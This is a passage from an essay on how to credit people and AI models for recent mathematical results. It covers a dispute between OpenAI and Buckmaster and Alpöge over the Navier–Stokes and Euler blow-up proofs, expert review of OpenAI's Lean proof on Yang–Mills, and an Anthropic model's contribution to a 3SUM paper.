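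The Madrid mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the strategy of using an outside force. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had pursued it with the help of language models. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, Buckmaster dates their proof of blow-up for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, to 15 August. OpenAI started work on 1 September.

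Buckmaster says that OpenAI heard about their progress and adopted an approach that almost nobody else was using. He had been putting drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and says he got no answer when he asked whether the company's model had trained on them. He also says that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, twice asked for Alpöge to be removed as an author and asked him, "Why would you ruin your career?" But Buckmaster also said that he had not seen OpenAI's proof, did not know whether it had used his data, and was not accusing anyone of anything.

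OpenAI agrees that its effort began with a rumour that two of the Millennium Prize Problems had been solved, which made it want to try its new model on all the open ones. By its account, it gave every version of the Navier–Stokes problem to different groups of agents. Other agents solved the version of the Euler problem that has no outside force, a different result from Buckmaster and Alpöge's, and this persuaded the company to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and it acknowledges that the pair were first to solve the Euler problem with a force.

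TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* gives Bubeck's version of the private talks. He says he never asked to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work. One option under discussion was for Buckmaster to be lead author of a rewritten version of OpenAI's proof, and Bubeck thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of that version. He apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career and says he took it back immediately. Neither account has been independently tested.

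The but-for test could wrongly give Buckmaster and Alpöge credit for OpenAI's proof. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that the company tried the problem because of the rumours, so without Buckmaster and Alpöge it might not have found the proof that week. A rumour that someone has succeeded may show others that a problem is worth trying, but that doesn't earn credit for the proof, because the rumour contains no mathematics.

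The pair would have a much better claim to credit if their drafts had helped shape the model, because then their ability would partly explain why the proof is correct. In its announcement, OpenAI called this unlikely but said it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. TNW lists evidence that could help settle this: which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on that data, and the agents' logs.

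Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa deserve credit whichever account is true. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes OpenAI's solution as following a strategy closely related to one suggested by the two of them and Fan Zheng, whose work OpenAI's paper cites. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story.

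People also disagree about how much OpenAI's staff contributed. Bubeck told Alpöge that the model had needed "very little human input", and Buckmaster says this turned out to be untrue. OpenAI says people chose the problems, moved agents between problems, encouraged different approaches, and used Codex to pass the most useful ideas between groups. Bubeck says the team lacked research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and could not contribute meaningfully to the mathematics. These statements are compatible if the staff directed the search and the agents found the argument. In that case, the staff deserve credit for directing the search well, much as a hospital does for designing a good procedure.

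In his message to Alpöge, Bubeck also offered the pair all the academic honours for the result. The offer may have been generous, but by OpenAI's own account the pair had done none of the work on this proof. If they had accepted, the public record would have credited the proof to people whose abilities did not produce it. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize itself.

Nobody can calculate Shapley values for this proof, because that would require knowing what each possible group would have achieved without the others. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so OpenAI could in principle remove the Madrid papers from it and rerun the agents. But a model that had already learned from those papers would still benefit from them. Buckmaster and Alpöge's later work doesn't settle the question either. On 20 November, they released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blow-up with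 no outside force, which Terence Tao discussed in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). The proof shows how far they could go, but they had already seen OpenAI's announcement.

Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, warned in September that a rumour can now set off a huge AI effort to solve a problem before the people who started on it can finish. He fears that researchers will stop sharing promising ideas, Live Science reports. This is a practical reason to credit early ideas generously. If researchers get little credit for a strategy once a machine has completed the proof, they have less reason to publish it.

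### Yang–Mills and 3SUM

In October 2026, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical object. A committee of five outside experts reviewed the proof and reported in November in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). They agreed that a computer settles whether a formal proof is valid. The harder question was whether the theorem proved is the one OpenAI announced.

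In an update on 3 November, Douglas and colleagues described comparing the definitions in the Lean proof with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. The theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The committee therefore deserves some credit for the warrant others now have for believing the result, but none for finding the proof.

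Douglas and colleagues also found that the earlier work the construction relies on was "not properly credited". Lean can't detect this fault, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who is credited for its ideas. Their statement doesn't identify that work, so readers can't judge from it how large the omission is.

The committee's conduct was also controversial, because it had held back OpenAI's material while it checked the proof and the attribution. It argued that a short, fixed delay lets experts publish a result with an explanation of what it establishes. But it accepted that both sides had good arguments and that a group applying such a policy should not also set it. On 25 November it released everything it still held, marked as unassessed. A delay protects earlier researchers from an announcement that leaves them out, but it also prevents them from examining the proof and making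 their own case.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, an October 2026 paper by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, raises the question of credit, though there has been no public dispute over it. 3SUM is the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Computer scientists had widely assumed that the time needed must grow roughly with the square of the list's length, but the paper lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. It also refutes a similar assumption about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network.

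An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two authors simplified and strengthened it, as Vassilevska Williams explained in a note on the write-up. By the but-for test, there would have been no proof that month without the model, and the proof would have been weaker and harder to read without the authors. Both contributions matter to other researchers, who have to understand an argument before they can build on it. Only the two people are listed as authors, so a reader who missed the note would credit them with the model's discovery.
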